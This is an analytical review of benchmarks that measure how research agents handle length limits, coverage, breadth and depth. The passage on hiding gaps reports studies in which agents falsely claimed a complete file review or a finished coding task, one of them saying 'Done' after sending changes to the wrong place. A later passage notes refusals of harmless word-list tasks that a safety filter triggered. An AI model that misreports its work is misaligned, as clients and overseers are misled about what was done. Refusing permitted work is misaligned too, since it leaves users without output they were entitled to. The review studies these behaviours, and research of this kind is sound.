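For agents that do their own searching, the best evidence is a small rerun in *DRBench Pro*. The paper's main test sets no length, and average report length ranges from 630 words for Gemma 4 31B to 8,987 for Perplexity's research agent. To see how much the scores depended on this freedom, Huang and colleagues reran seven models on 24 requests, one per subject area, with a target of 1,200 words. Each model again worked as a research agent on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, where it split the request into three parts, searched and read pages for each part, checked its notes for gaps and then wrote the report.

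| Model | Mean words, no target | Mean words, 1,200 target | Deviation from target | Coverage, no target | Coverage, 1,200 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 | 1,198 | 0% | 49.1% | 43.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 | 1,350 | +12% | 45.1% | 41.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 | 1,496 | +25% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 | 1,225 | +2% | 43.2% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 | 1,239 | +3% | 36.9% | 38.1% |
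| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 | 1,163 | −3% | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 1,035 | −14% | 32.1% | 34.0% |

Four of the seven averages are within 5% of the target, which looks much better than the results in *MA-Bench*. But some of these results are less impressive than others because the models' reports started at different lengths. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 9% over 1,200 words before it was given a target. Qwen3.8 Max had to cut its reports nearly in half and did so. GLM 5.2 had much less to cut but made only about 30% of the reduction needed.

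More importantly, these are averages over 24 reports, so many of the individual reports may still have been over the limit. In *MA-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.1's briefs averaged 2,811 words, well within the limit, but 39 of the 50 were too long. A content filter had cut off nine of the briefs mid-sentence, which lowered the average.

Qwen3.8-Max, a more ordinary example, wrote briefs in *MA-Bench* that ranged from 16% below their average length to 22% above it. If its research reports varied as much around 1,198 words, they would run from about 1,010 to 1,460 words. The tasks are different, though, so the real spread could be narrower or wider.

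### What the limit costs in content

To measure what a limit costs, one needs a score for content. *MA-Bench* gives every required item a weight: 9 if missing it would break the analysis, 5 if missing it would materially weaken the analysis, and 2 for a useful nuance. It also lists wrong moves, such as stating a tentative finding as fact, with penalties of 5 or 9. The score is

$$S = \frac{\text{weight of required items met} - \text{penalties for wrong moves made}}{\text{total weight of required items}}$$

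Suppose a rubric has three required items with weights of 9, 5 and 2, and one wrong move with a penalty of 9. A brief that meets the first two items and avoids the wrong move scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three but makes the wrong move scores 7/16, or 0.44. A longer brief can therefore score lower, even if it meets more of the required items, when the added text contains mistakes.

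Removing the length limit raised the average model's score by 0.098, and eighteen of the twenty models did better. GPT-6 Astra rose from 0.485 to 0.562, GPT-5.4 from 0.370 to 0.493, and Claude Opus 5 from 0.514 to 0.699, which moved it from third place to first. In a scenario of average size, Astra's gain is equivalent to about six items of the most important kind, and Claude Opus 5's to about fifteen. The other two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, scored slightly lower, but the limit had never constrained them.

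Part of Claude Opus 5's gain comes from graders reading text that they had previously cut off, because 27 of its 30 briefs had exceeded the limit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 had no text cut off, so their gains are a better estimate of what a model leaves out in order to comply. Even these gains probably overstate how much the limit itself forces a model to leave out, since both models stopped well short of 3,000 words and could have kept more by using them all.

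The loss in score also looks small next to the reduction in length. Astra's brief under the limit was a third as long as its unlimited one and kept 86% of the score. GPT-5.4 kept 75% with a similar cut. A second judge model also gave higher scores without the limit, so the gain isn't specific to one grader. But neither judge deducts points for the time it takes to read 7,000 words, and a commander with half an hour might still prefer the shorter brief.

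In the 1,200-word rerun, coverage fell for five models and rose for two, with no simple relationship to the change in length. Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports by 47% and lost 5.8 percentage points of coverage, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cut its reports by only 15% and lost 5.0 points. Gemma 4 31B wrote 61% more and gained 1.9 points, but Qwen3.7 Plus wrote about a third more and lost 2.4. Since the agents searched again for the rerun, some of the change may come from different sources rather than from shorter text. With 24 reports per model, changes of one or two points could easily be chance.

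Longer reports tend to score higher in other tests of research agents too. *RubricAtlas* (2026) grades ten agents with rubrics drawn from expert reports. Scores were 9.2 points higher per unit of log length under one judge model and 5.7 under another. If the logarithm is natural, a report twice as long scores about six and four points more, respectively. The study doesn't treat length as the cause, partly because agents that wrote more on a task also tended to read more pages. Its top agent, Claude, won only 52% of comparisons with reports of matching length, while GLM won 60%.

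A short report can also cover more than a long one. In the main test of *DRBench Pro*, Grok 4.5's reports averaged 1,732 words and covered more than those of Perplexity's research agent, which averaged 8,987. So a limit reduces coverage least when the writer meets it by leaving out connecting phrases, restatements and background the reader already knows, and most when the writer cuts facts instead.

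### When the limit cannot hold everything

*MA-Bench* asks for twelve sections in 3,000 words, which is tight but workable at 250 words each. The prompt makes this harder by also asking the model to be thorough, to give exact names, dates and figures, and to cite a document for every finding. The rubrics list about 110 required items per scenario, so a brief that included them all would have about 27 words for each. The benchmark contains no human-written briefs, so nobody has shown that a person could fit them all in. When there isn't room for both, the prompt puts coverage of the sections ahead of depth.

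Most clients don't say whether coverage or the length limit matters more when the two conflict. Someone may ask for the history, costs, risks and main competitors of forty companies in 1,000 words, which leaves 25 words per company. An agent can work this out before it starts its research, and that is the best time to raise the problem, because a question takes the client a minute to answer, while a long search in the wrong direction can waste an hour. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* includes guidelines to ask clarifying questions when necessary and to be "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", which most naturally means being as thorough as the limit allows.

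If nobody is available to answer, the better default is to keep to the limit, give every named item at least a line, use the remaining words where a mistake would matter most, and offer a longer version. Zhang and colleagues penalise short texts more heavily because a long text is easier to repair, and the same reason can also be used to argue for going over the limit. That argument is weaker when the client has set a maximum. The reader may have ten minutes, or a form may cut the text automatically, and cutting a report well takes some of the expertise the client wanted from the agent.

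The agent should also say what it left out. A sentence such as "For length, this report gives no cost figures for the twelve smallest companies" takes thirteen words and lets the client decide whether the gap matters. The agent can't list every omission, because a report leaves out nearly everything known about its subject, but it clearly should mention anything the request named that the report dropped or treated only in passing. If the client didn't name something but would be harmed by not knowing it, such as a dangerous side effect, the agent should make room for it in the report rather than only note the omission.

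There is little direct evidence on whether agents behave this way. *ConInstruct* (2025) tests whether models notice conflicting instructions, but it sets length demands only against each other, not against demands for content. A conflict between length and content is harder to detect than a contradiction such as "under 100 words" and "over 200 words", because the request may still be possible to meet. A report can cover forty companies in 1,000 words, for example, if the client will accept almost nothing about each.

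Studies of other kinds of work suggest that agents often hide gaps in their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files and left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines false claims by programming agents about their own work. About a third of the claims (110) overstated how complete the work was. One agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place, so the person who had asked for them never received them.

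Neither study involved a word limit, and an agent that leaves something out for lack of space may be more likely to say so than one that skipped a file. But the scoring in *MA-Bench* gives a model no reason to disclose the omission. A required item passes only if the brief contains it, so a sentence admitting that it was left out earns no credit and takes up words that could have covered another item.

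## Do reports cover every item the request names?

Breadth is easiest to check when the request lists its items and each item is a single word. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, IFScale. A model must write a professional business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. The words, such as "accountability" and "strategy", come from the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. Twenty models each wrote five reports for each list length, and a program searched each report for the exact words. A model got another attempt if it returned a bare list, a refusal or an incoherent text, so the results are not limited to first attempts.

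The table gives the average share of the listed words that six of the models included.

| Model | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
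| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline as the number of required words grows. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stay almost perfect up to 150 required words or more and then fall steeply. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet decline steadily. Llama 4 Scout drops sharply early on and levels off at about 7% of the words, and other models with the same pattern level off at up to 15%. Some of these words may not be there because of the instruction, since a business report would probably use a few of them anyway.

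Even o3, whose average was among the best, included 97.8% of 250 requested words, so its reports omitted five or six words on average. A model's results can also vary widely between runs. Llama 4 Maverick included an average of 28% of 500 requested words, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points over five reports. Four reports with 10% of the words and one with 100% would give almost exactly those figures.

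Models were more likely to miss words near the end of the list. With a list of 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini missed words in the last third 3.4 times as often as words in the first third. This bias was almost absent with very short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 words for most models, and then shrank on longer lists. For weak models, it shrank partly because a model that misses 90% of all the words can't miss the last ones much more often than the first.

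Most of the errors were omissions. The program also counted altered forms as errors, such as "accountable" where the list had "accountability", but at 500 words omissions were 4 to 35 times as common, depending on the model. Altered forms matter little outside this test, because a client who asks for a section on accountability won't mind the word "accountable".

Short reports were part of the problem for some models. Given a list of 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, or three per required word, and the coherence of its reports fell below the level the researchers considered plausible for a business report. Most other models stayed coherent however long the list was.

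### The same test in 2026

The original test is too easy for newer models. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran it in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026). It first retested three of the old models and reproduced their curves fairly closely. The newer models then included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the lists until the models failed.

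DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave out requested words when the list reached about 750, and it missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 handled longer lists but included only about half the words at 5,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000, and GPT-5.5 included 99% at 5,000, though it dipped at 4,000. These results come from few runs, with only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in the whole experiment, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

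Models also fail in different ways now. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and delivered little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused, apparently because combinations of harmless words triggered a safety filter. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway, with a note that thousands of required terms couldn't fit into a coherent report, so the client at least knew the report was incomplete.

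Arize treats the word lists as a stand-in for instructions in general, while acknowledging that they measure only whether named items appear. That is a generous assumption, because a model can satisfy "include the word *risk*" with a passing phrase, but a request to cover a project's risks calls for a passage that someone could use. A model can also work through a list of words almost mechanically, one sentence after another. The rerun is therefore good evidence that current models no longer leave items out of a long list, but weak evidence that they cover those items properly.

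### Meeting every requirement at once

A client who needs every item should look at the compliance rate, which falls much faster than the average. If a model meets each of $k$ requirements with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = p^k$$

If a model covers each named item 95% of the time, it will cover all twelve items in a request in only 54% of its reports. To cover all twelve in 90% of reports, it must cover each item about 99.1% of the time. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on a list of 5,000, which means it left out about 50.

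*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how well five models followed 10 to 160 rules when writing short essays, using rules that a program could check. Five of the rules set the word range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40, and none with 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with 20 and 40 rules, but met every rule in only 2% of its essays with 80.

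Under the independence assumption, Claude Sonnet 5's results imply a success rate per rule of 99.4% with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Two things therefore happen as the list grows. There are more chances to fail, and each rule becomes a little less reliable. (A short essay may also run out of room for dozens of required words, so the figures for 80 rules and above could be harsher than a long report would produce.)

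The kind of requirement matters at least as much as the number. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave fifteen models up to twelve requirements at once, drawn from 36 types, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a letter to avoid, or a limit on the length of every word. With eight requirements, the models met each one 41% of the time on average, but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, met all of them in less than half of its responses once there were seven.

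GPT-5.5 can include nearly all of 5,000 given words, yet usually fails to meet seven mixed requirements together. The two results are compatible because Vasileva included many requirements that a model has to track throughout the text. Compliance fell twice as fast for requirements about the text's structure as for those about vocabulary, and including given words was among the types of requirement for which it fell least. Covering a named topic in a report is probably harder than including a word but easier than meeting a requirement that applies to the whole text, because the model doesn't have to keep tracking the topic once it has written the passage.

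The order of the requirements made almost no difference in this test. This is consistent with IFScale, where the bias towards early items was also nearly absent on short lists. With twelve items, a client has little reason to worry about which comes last.

### Items at set points in a long text

Some requests name both an item and the place where it belongs. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models from 2024 and earlier, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The models had to write very long texts in many parts, such as a diary with an entry for every week of the year or a design for a 100-floor skyscraper. Each request included instructions for particular parts. For example, the skyscraper might need a gym on the 34th floor, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th upwards.

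Some models wrote nearly all the parts the test asked for but followed few of the special instructions about what to put in them. In the shorter version of the test, which called for about 16,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini wrote 97% of the parts but carried out only 33% of the special instructions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 94% of the parts and carried out 22% of the instructions. Other models stopped early or wrote only the parts that had special instructions.

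The models followed the instructions best near the beginning of their output. Adherence dropped noticeably after about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words) and kept falling towards 16,000. Repeating instructions, such as putting a garden on every tenth floor, were the hardest, perhaps because the model must keep track of both its position and the rule. A typical report would end about where the decline began, but a research agent's longest reports would run well past it.

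### Coverage of the twelve sections in *MA-Bench*

The military briefs in *MA-Bench* are a closer match to what an expert report has to cover than single words or skyscraper floors, because the request named twelve sections and the rubrics list about 110 required items for each scenario. The table gives the share of those items that the briefs satisfied in each section. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pooled 540 briefs by sixteen of their twenty models for this analysis.

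| Section named in the request | Required items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 71.9% |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66.2% |
| Restated mission | 54.9% |
| Known facts | 49.0% |
| Operational environment and threat | 47.5% |
| Risk | 45.8% |
| Assumptions | 42.3% |
| Specified, implied and essential tasks | 41.5% |
| Forces and resources | 40.9% |
| Objectives and criteria for comparing plans | 39.1% |
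| Decision points and areas to watch | 38.0% |
| Commander's critical information requirements | 30.7% |

The models did best on sections whose content the documents state directly, such as what the force must and must not do. They did worst on the commander's critical information requirements, the questions a commander needs answered before making particular decisions. To write those, a planner has to work out which decisions are coming.

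The same pattern appears when the items are sorted by where the answer comes from. The briefs satisfied 58% of the items stated in a single document, 49% of those that require combining several facts, and 33% of those that the planner must infer. The order was the same for every model. If most items in the information requirements section call for inference, that may largely explain the section's low scores.

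The 31% pass rate measures how much of the expected content the section held, not the share of briefs that had the section. A brief could include a section on information requirements, as requested, and still fail most of that section's rubric items, which average about 13 per scenario. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't report how many briefs contained all twelve sections, so their results don't show how often the models followed the instruction they were given.

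The word limit explains some of the missing content, but not how the sections rank by score. Cutting the overlong briefs at 3,000 words removed text from the end, yet the lowest-scoring section is fifth in the request. The 285 briefs that stayed under the limit still scored only 28% on information requirements and 36% on decision points.

With so little room, the models should have prioritized the most important content, but they did so only in part. They satisfied 57% of the items that experts had marked as critical and only 38% of those marked important, slightly less than the 42% for items marked as useful nuances.

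### Three omissions from one brief

One of Claude Opus 5's briefs is accurate and well sourced but incomplete. In the scenario, the United States is preparing an operation to protect civilians in Cuba. A paragraph in one of the documents lists who is willing to help. The United Kingdom, Jamaica, the Dominican Republic, Colombia and Mexico offer patrols or coordination; Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas would take in Cubans temporarily; and the UN refugee agency would supervise their reception.

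The brief cites that paragraph three times. It lists negotiating terms with the partners as a task and their consent as something the commander needs to know about. But it calls them "willing regional partners" without naming any of the seven governments, and its section on known facts doesn't mention partners. The judge model marked the item as failed because it required the names. A reader who checked the citations would have found nothing wrong, because the paragraph supports what the brief says. The staff officer who had to contact the governments would need to go back to the documents to find their names.

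Another of the model's three briefs on the same scenario lists all seven. So the model could find the fact and fit it within 3,000 words, but left it out on this run. If such omissions vary from run to run, a client can infer little about the next report from one good one.

The brief's section on information requirements has a different gap. Under the rubric, the section should ask whether the plans for possible later operations are ready and whether an aircraft carrier group is available, and link this to the recommendation that the commander must make to the national leadership. The brief asks about the carrier group but leaves out the plans and the recommendation. The request said to tie each requirement to the decision it supports, but the model had to identify the decisions itself, so the omission is partly a broken instruction and partly a missed expectation that the request never stated.

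In the remaining case, the rubric item required the brief to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban government's hold on power. The brief lists the government's weaknesses in one section and recommends publishing evidence of the killings in another, but it never gives that explanation.

### Omissions and errors

Across all 540 briefs, the average brief failed about 59 of its 110 required items. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used keyword rules to sort the judge model's explanations for these failures:

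| Type of failure | Share of failed required items |
|---|---|
| Omitted entirely | 60.2% |
| Incomplete | 8.2% |
| In the wrong section | 2.5% |
| Unsupported by the source | 1.0% |
| Incorrect | 0.7% |
| Not classified | 27.6% |

A large share of the failures is unclassified, so the 60% figure for omissions is rough. Omissions make up 83% of the classified failures. They are the largest category for every model, at 54% to 66% of its failures. They also account for two thirds of the failures on facts that a single document states, so difficult inference can't be the only cause.

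More than 2% of what the briefs contain could be wrong. A required item tests whether something is present, so a brief usually fails it by leaving that thing out. The judge model also isn't given the source documents, so it would miss an invented figure that no rubric item mentions.

The wrong moves listed in the rubric, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact, give a better idea of the errors. Each scenario has about sixteen on average, and the briefs made about four of them. They were most common in the section on known facts, where the briefs made 44% of the listed mistakes. Errors are therefore not rare, but omissions are much more numerous, with at least 35 required items missing from a typical brief.

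IFScale's keyword lists and *MA-Bench*'s expert rubrics are very different tests, but most failures on both are omissions. The causes may differ. A model given 500 keywords and no firm limit on its report probably loses track of some of them, while a model given 3,000 words to cover 110 items has to leave things out, however well it chooses.

### Experts' lists of required content

The benchmark *DEER* adds evidence from outside the military and from agents that search for their own sources. Its 50 tasks cover 13 subjects and are based on very hard exam questions. Experts turned each question into a request for a report, removing the answer but keeping directions about scope and the comparisons to make. They then listed the content that an adequate report should contain. A judge model uses this list as guidance when it scores a report from 1 to 10 on each of 101 general rubric items.

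Research agents scored between 7.1 and 7.5 for format and style, but only between 4.2 and 4.8 for fulfilling the request. The gap suggests that presentation is a poor guide to whether a report does what the client asked. The scale measures quality as well as coverage, so a score of 4.8 doesn't mean that a report covers 48% of the required content. The agents scored especially badly on scope, meaning whether a report makes clear what it covers, what it leaves out and what it assumes.

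Searching for sources didn't help the models fulfil the request, and it often went with lower scores:

| Model | Reasoning only | Reasoning and search | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.54 | 5.50 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.08 | 4.57 | 4.51 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.03 | 4.22 | 4.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.96 | not tested | 4.66 |

The paper attributes the loss to material from many sources, which can blur the definition of the problem and the structure of the argument. Long inputs may also weaken the influence of the instructions, as they seem to do for length. Neither explanation has been tested directly here. Search greatly improved the evidence for the reports' claims, raising Claude Opus 4.5's score for evidence from 2.3 to 6.9, so a client would have good reason to want it despite the loss. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems, and the size of the loss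 may have changed.

Even a grader can overlook missing content without a list to check against. Experts rated 45 of the reports, and five judge models then scored the same ones. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.64 with the experts' ratings when the judges had only the general rubric. The correlation rose to 0.73 when they also had the experts' lists of required content, fairly close to the 0.81 between experts.

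## How broad and how deep are agents' research reports?

Users usually give a research agent a subject and a few questions about it rather than a full list of items to cover, so the agent decides which directions to follow and how far. To judge those decisions, a grader needs to know roughly what the agent could have covered. Huang and colleagues used Wikipedia to work this out for *DRBench Pro*, and in October 2026 they published results for 16 agents.

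### The tree behind each request

They began with 48 topics, such as the temperance movement and the British entertainment mogul Lew Grade, taking two from each of 24 subject areas. From the Wikipedia article on each topic, Claude Opus 4.8 picked 50 linked articles. It then picked up to five articles linked from each of those, and repeated that step once. This gave each topic a tree of about 1,500 articles, all within three links of it.

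Each branch of the tree consists of one of the 50 articles and everything beyond it, and represents one research direction. For each topic, Claude chose three sets of ten branches, where each set could make a sensible research project. This gives 144 cases. For each case, Claude then wrote a request in the voice of a curious non-expert and one rubric item for every link in the ten branches, for a total of 44,102 items across all cases. A typical case has 10 items one link from the topic, 50 items two links away and 246 items three links away, so four fifths of the items are at the outer edge of the tree.

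The agents see only the request, which does not name the hidden items. Claude's instructions forbade it to mention the ten directions or turn the tree into a checklist. Huang and colleagues compared 24 of the requests with 7,385 hidden article titles and found that only eight titles appeared in the requests. Some requests discourage the agent from being exhaustive. The one on temperance asks for an account "without simply listing every organization or figure involved", while every hidden item checks for a specific link between two articles. An agent that follows this request by picking a few telling examples will miss many items.

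### From items to scores

The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Only a satisfied item counts as 1, and the others count as 0. The breadth score then builds up from the outer edge of the tree. An item with nothing beyond it keeps its own mark, and every other item gets

$$B = 0.6x + 0.4\,\bar{b}$$

where $x$ is the item's own mark and $\bar{b}$ is the average breadth score of the items directly beyond it. The report's breadth is the plain average of its ten branches.

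Depth uses the formula given earlier for a single chain, $D = 0.25x + 0.75d\,(0.75 + 0.25x)$. Where the chain divides, $d$ has to combine several scores. Huang and colleagues sort them from highest to lowest and give each one half the weight of the one before. With five scores, the best gets 52% of the weight and the worst 3%. They combine the ten branches in the same way, so a report's best branch supplies about half the weight in its depth score and the second best a quarter. The overall score for a report is

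$$S = \sqrt{B \times D}$$

which is low if either part is low.

Two imaginary reports on a full tree of 310 items show that reports covering very different numbers of items can get the same overall score. The first covers only the ten items nearest the topic. Every branch then has a breadth of 0.6 and a depth of 0.25, so the overall score is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.25}$, or 0.39. The second covers all 62 items in two directions and ignores the other eight directions. Its breadth is 0.2 and its depth is 0.75, so its overall score is also 0.39.

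Much the same happened with real reports on Lew Grade. The request asks how Grade moved from television into expensive international films in the 1970s, why some of them succeeded and others failed, and how he lost control of his company. Perplexity's research agent scored 27.33 for breadth and 55.19 for depth, and Grok 4.5 scored 54.48 and 29.82:

$$\sqrt{27.33 \times 55.19} = 38.8 \qquad \sqrt{54.48 \times 29.82} = 40.3$$

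The two reports have almost equal totals but are nearly opposite in breadth and depth. A client who wanted a survey of Grade's career would be better off with Grok's report, and one who wanted a few parts of it covered in depth would prefer Perplexity's.

The overall score is also easy to misread as the share of items covered. A report that included all 60 items within two links of the topic, and none of the 250 farther away, would cover about 19% of the items but score 61%. That score is higher than any agent's average in the test.

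### Scores of the sixteen agents

The agents fall into three groups: products sold for deep research, ordinary models using their vendor's web search, and models in the fixed Wikipedia workflow that Huang and colleagues also used for the 1,200-word rerun.

| Agent | Group | Overall | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Web search | 57.0 | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | Web search | 51.0 | 49.1 | 53.7 |
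| o3 Deep Research | Product | 49.5 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Fixed workflow | 47.9 | 46.6 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Web search | 47.8 | 43.1 | 54.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Product | 46.1 | 40.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Web search | 45.5 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | Fixed workflow | 45.3 | 44.6 | 47.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | Fixed workflow | 45.3 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | Web search | 44.8 | 40.9 | 50.2 |
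| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Fixed workflow | 42.6 | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Fixed workflow | 39.2 | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Web search | 36.5 | 31.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Fixed workflow | 36.1 | 35.4 | 37.9 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Product | 35.2 | 29.3 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Fixed workflow | 32.0 | 30.4 | 34.8 |

Claude Opus 5 scored highest for both breadth and depth, and had the highest overall score in 23 of the 24 subject areas. The columns are useful for comparing agents with each other, but not for comparing an agent's breadth with its depth. Every agent scored higher for depth, but the depth score depends mostly on a report's best directions, while the breadth score gives neglected directions the same weight as the others.

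Products sold for deep research had no clear advantage over ordinary models with a search tool. Perplexity's research agent scored four points higher for depth than Sonar Reasoning Pro, the company's ordinary model with search, but one point lower for breadth. The agent's reports were three times as long.

The setup around a model can matter as much as the model. Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points higher overall in the fixed workflow than with its vendor's search, and most of the gain was in breadth. The workflow's check for gaps should help the model notice directions it has neglected. But the workflow also sends the model to the encyclopedia that the hidden rubric items came from, so some of the gain may reflect a better match between sources and rubric.

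Retrieving more pages did not always lead to a higher score. For a request about the restaurant chain Horn & Hardart, GLM 5.2 retrieved 112 pages and wrote a 2,214-word report that scored 29%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash retrieved 43 pages and wrote a 1,372-word report that scored 46%.

Average scores ranged from 54% in software development to 29% in the industrial category. But each category has only two topics, and the industrial ones are a Victorian mill village and an English maker of motorcycles and arms. Agents may know less about those two than about industry in general.

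### Checks on the scores

Three experts rated 72 of the reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality, without knowing which agent had written them. Huang and colleagues then compared how the experts and the formulas ranked the six reports on each request, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.78 for breadth, 0.81 for depth and 0.83 overall. Ranking reports only by the share of items they covered gave a correlation of just 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings, which is a good reason to use the more complicated formulas.

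The comparison leaves it unclear whether the depth score measures depth in particular. Huang and colleagues compare the score only with the experts' ratings of depth, so it might match their ratings of breadth or overall quality just as well. The six agents' reports also had very different average lengths, from about 1,500 words to 9,000. If the experts and the formula both gave longer reports higher scores, they would agree for that reason alone.

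The judge model's verdicts on single items look sound. On 3,695 items that people had also marked, the judge had an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

How high agents score depends heavily on which model builds the tree. For ten cases, Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, build new trees, requests and items around the same topics. Claude Opus 5's average fell from 57% to 40%, Grok 4.5's from 51% to 38%, and Sonar Reasoning Pro's from 44% to 26%. The four models they compared kept the same order, although Claude's lead over Grok halved. The ranking is therefore more reliable than a figure such as the best agent's 57% coverage, which depends on the checklist as well as the agent.

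### What agents find and then leave out

An item can be missing from a report because the agent never found it, or because the agent found it and left it out. To separate these two causes, Huang and colleagues applied the rubric to both the retrieved material and the finished reports, using 24 requests and the seven models in the fixed workflow. The reports did not fully cover 47% of the items that the retrieved material fully covered.

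| Model | Breadth of retrieved material | Breadth of report | Items kept, one link away | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 49 | 44 | 88% | 63% | 46% |
| GLM 5.2 | 55 | 46 | 84% | 50% | 30% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53 | 43 | 79% | 55% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49 | 44 | 90% | 50% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 | 35 | 75% | 52% | 34% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 53 | 34 | 66% | 29% | 16% |
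| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 30 | 67% | 48% | 23% |

Every model kept fewer of the items that were further from the topic. Qwen3.8 Max, which kept the most overall, retained 88% of the items one link away and 46% of those three links away. Someone who has to shorten a text would probably make similar cuts, and some of the distant items are dispensable. In the roguelike case, one distant item is about the seed numbers that programs use to generate random maps, and Huang and colleagues describe it as an optional extension. The 47% loss therefore includes both sensible editing and mistakes, and nobody has measured the share of each.

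The breadth of a report depends heavily on the stages after retrieval. Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved broader material than Qwen3.8 Max but wrote far narrower reports. Its reports were also much shorter, at about 860 words in the main test against 2,300 for Qwen3.8 Max, so they had less room for breadth. A client who saw only the finished reports might conclude that Qwen3.7 Plus searched badly, when in fact it made poor use of what it found.

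Some of these losses may occur when the model takes notes, before it writes the report. It condenses the pages it reads into short notes and writes from the notes alone. The published figures compare only the first and last stages, so they can't show at which step each fact was lost.

Search is still a larger problem than writing the report by this measure. Even the broadest retrieved material scored only 55 out of 100. For every model, the retrieved material fell further below a perfect score than the report fell below the retrieved material.

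### Breadth, depth and instruction following in other tests

*DRBench Pro* has no separate score for following instructions. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, provide one next to scores for comprehensiveness and depth. Specialists wrote 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. For each task, a judge model draws up its own criteria, then scores the agent's report and a reference report side by side. The overall score is

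$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{points for the agent's report}}{\text{points for the agent's report} + \text{points for the reference}}$$

so 50 means that the report is as good as the reference. The first four research agents scored as follows:

| Research agent, 2025 | Comprehensiveness | Depth | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| OpenAI | 46.9 | 45.3 | 49.3 |
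| Perplexity | 40.7 | 39.4 | 46.4 |
| Grok | 38.0 | 35.4 | 46.3 |

The four agents are within three points of each other on instruction following and 13 points apart on depth. Agents that do what the request says about equally well can thus write reports of very different depth, at least in this judge's opinion. (Gemini is close to 50 throughout partly because the reference reports came from an earlier run of the same product.)

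The comprehensiveness column measures both breadth and depth. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026), which describes a newer agent tested on the same tasks, defines it as "Coverage breadth and depth of the research topic". The depth column measures the quality of the analysis rather than how well an agent follows a chain of facts.

Scores have risen since. The benchmark's repository, *deep research bench*, listed a top overall score of 56.2 in April 2026. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached 58.0 with the agent DuMate-DeepResearch, which means the judge gave its reports about 38% more points than the references. On a successor test, DeepResearch Bench II, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found that even the strongest systems met fewer than half of the rubric items. DuMate-DeepResearch has since scored 62% there. These are overall scores, so the gains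 could be in breadth, depth or something else.

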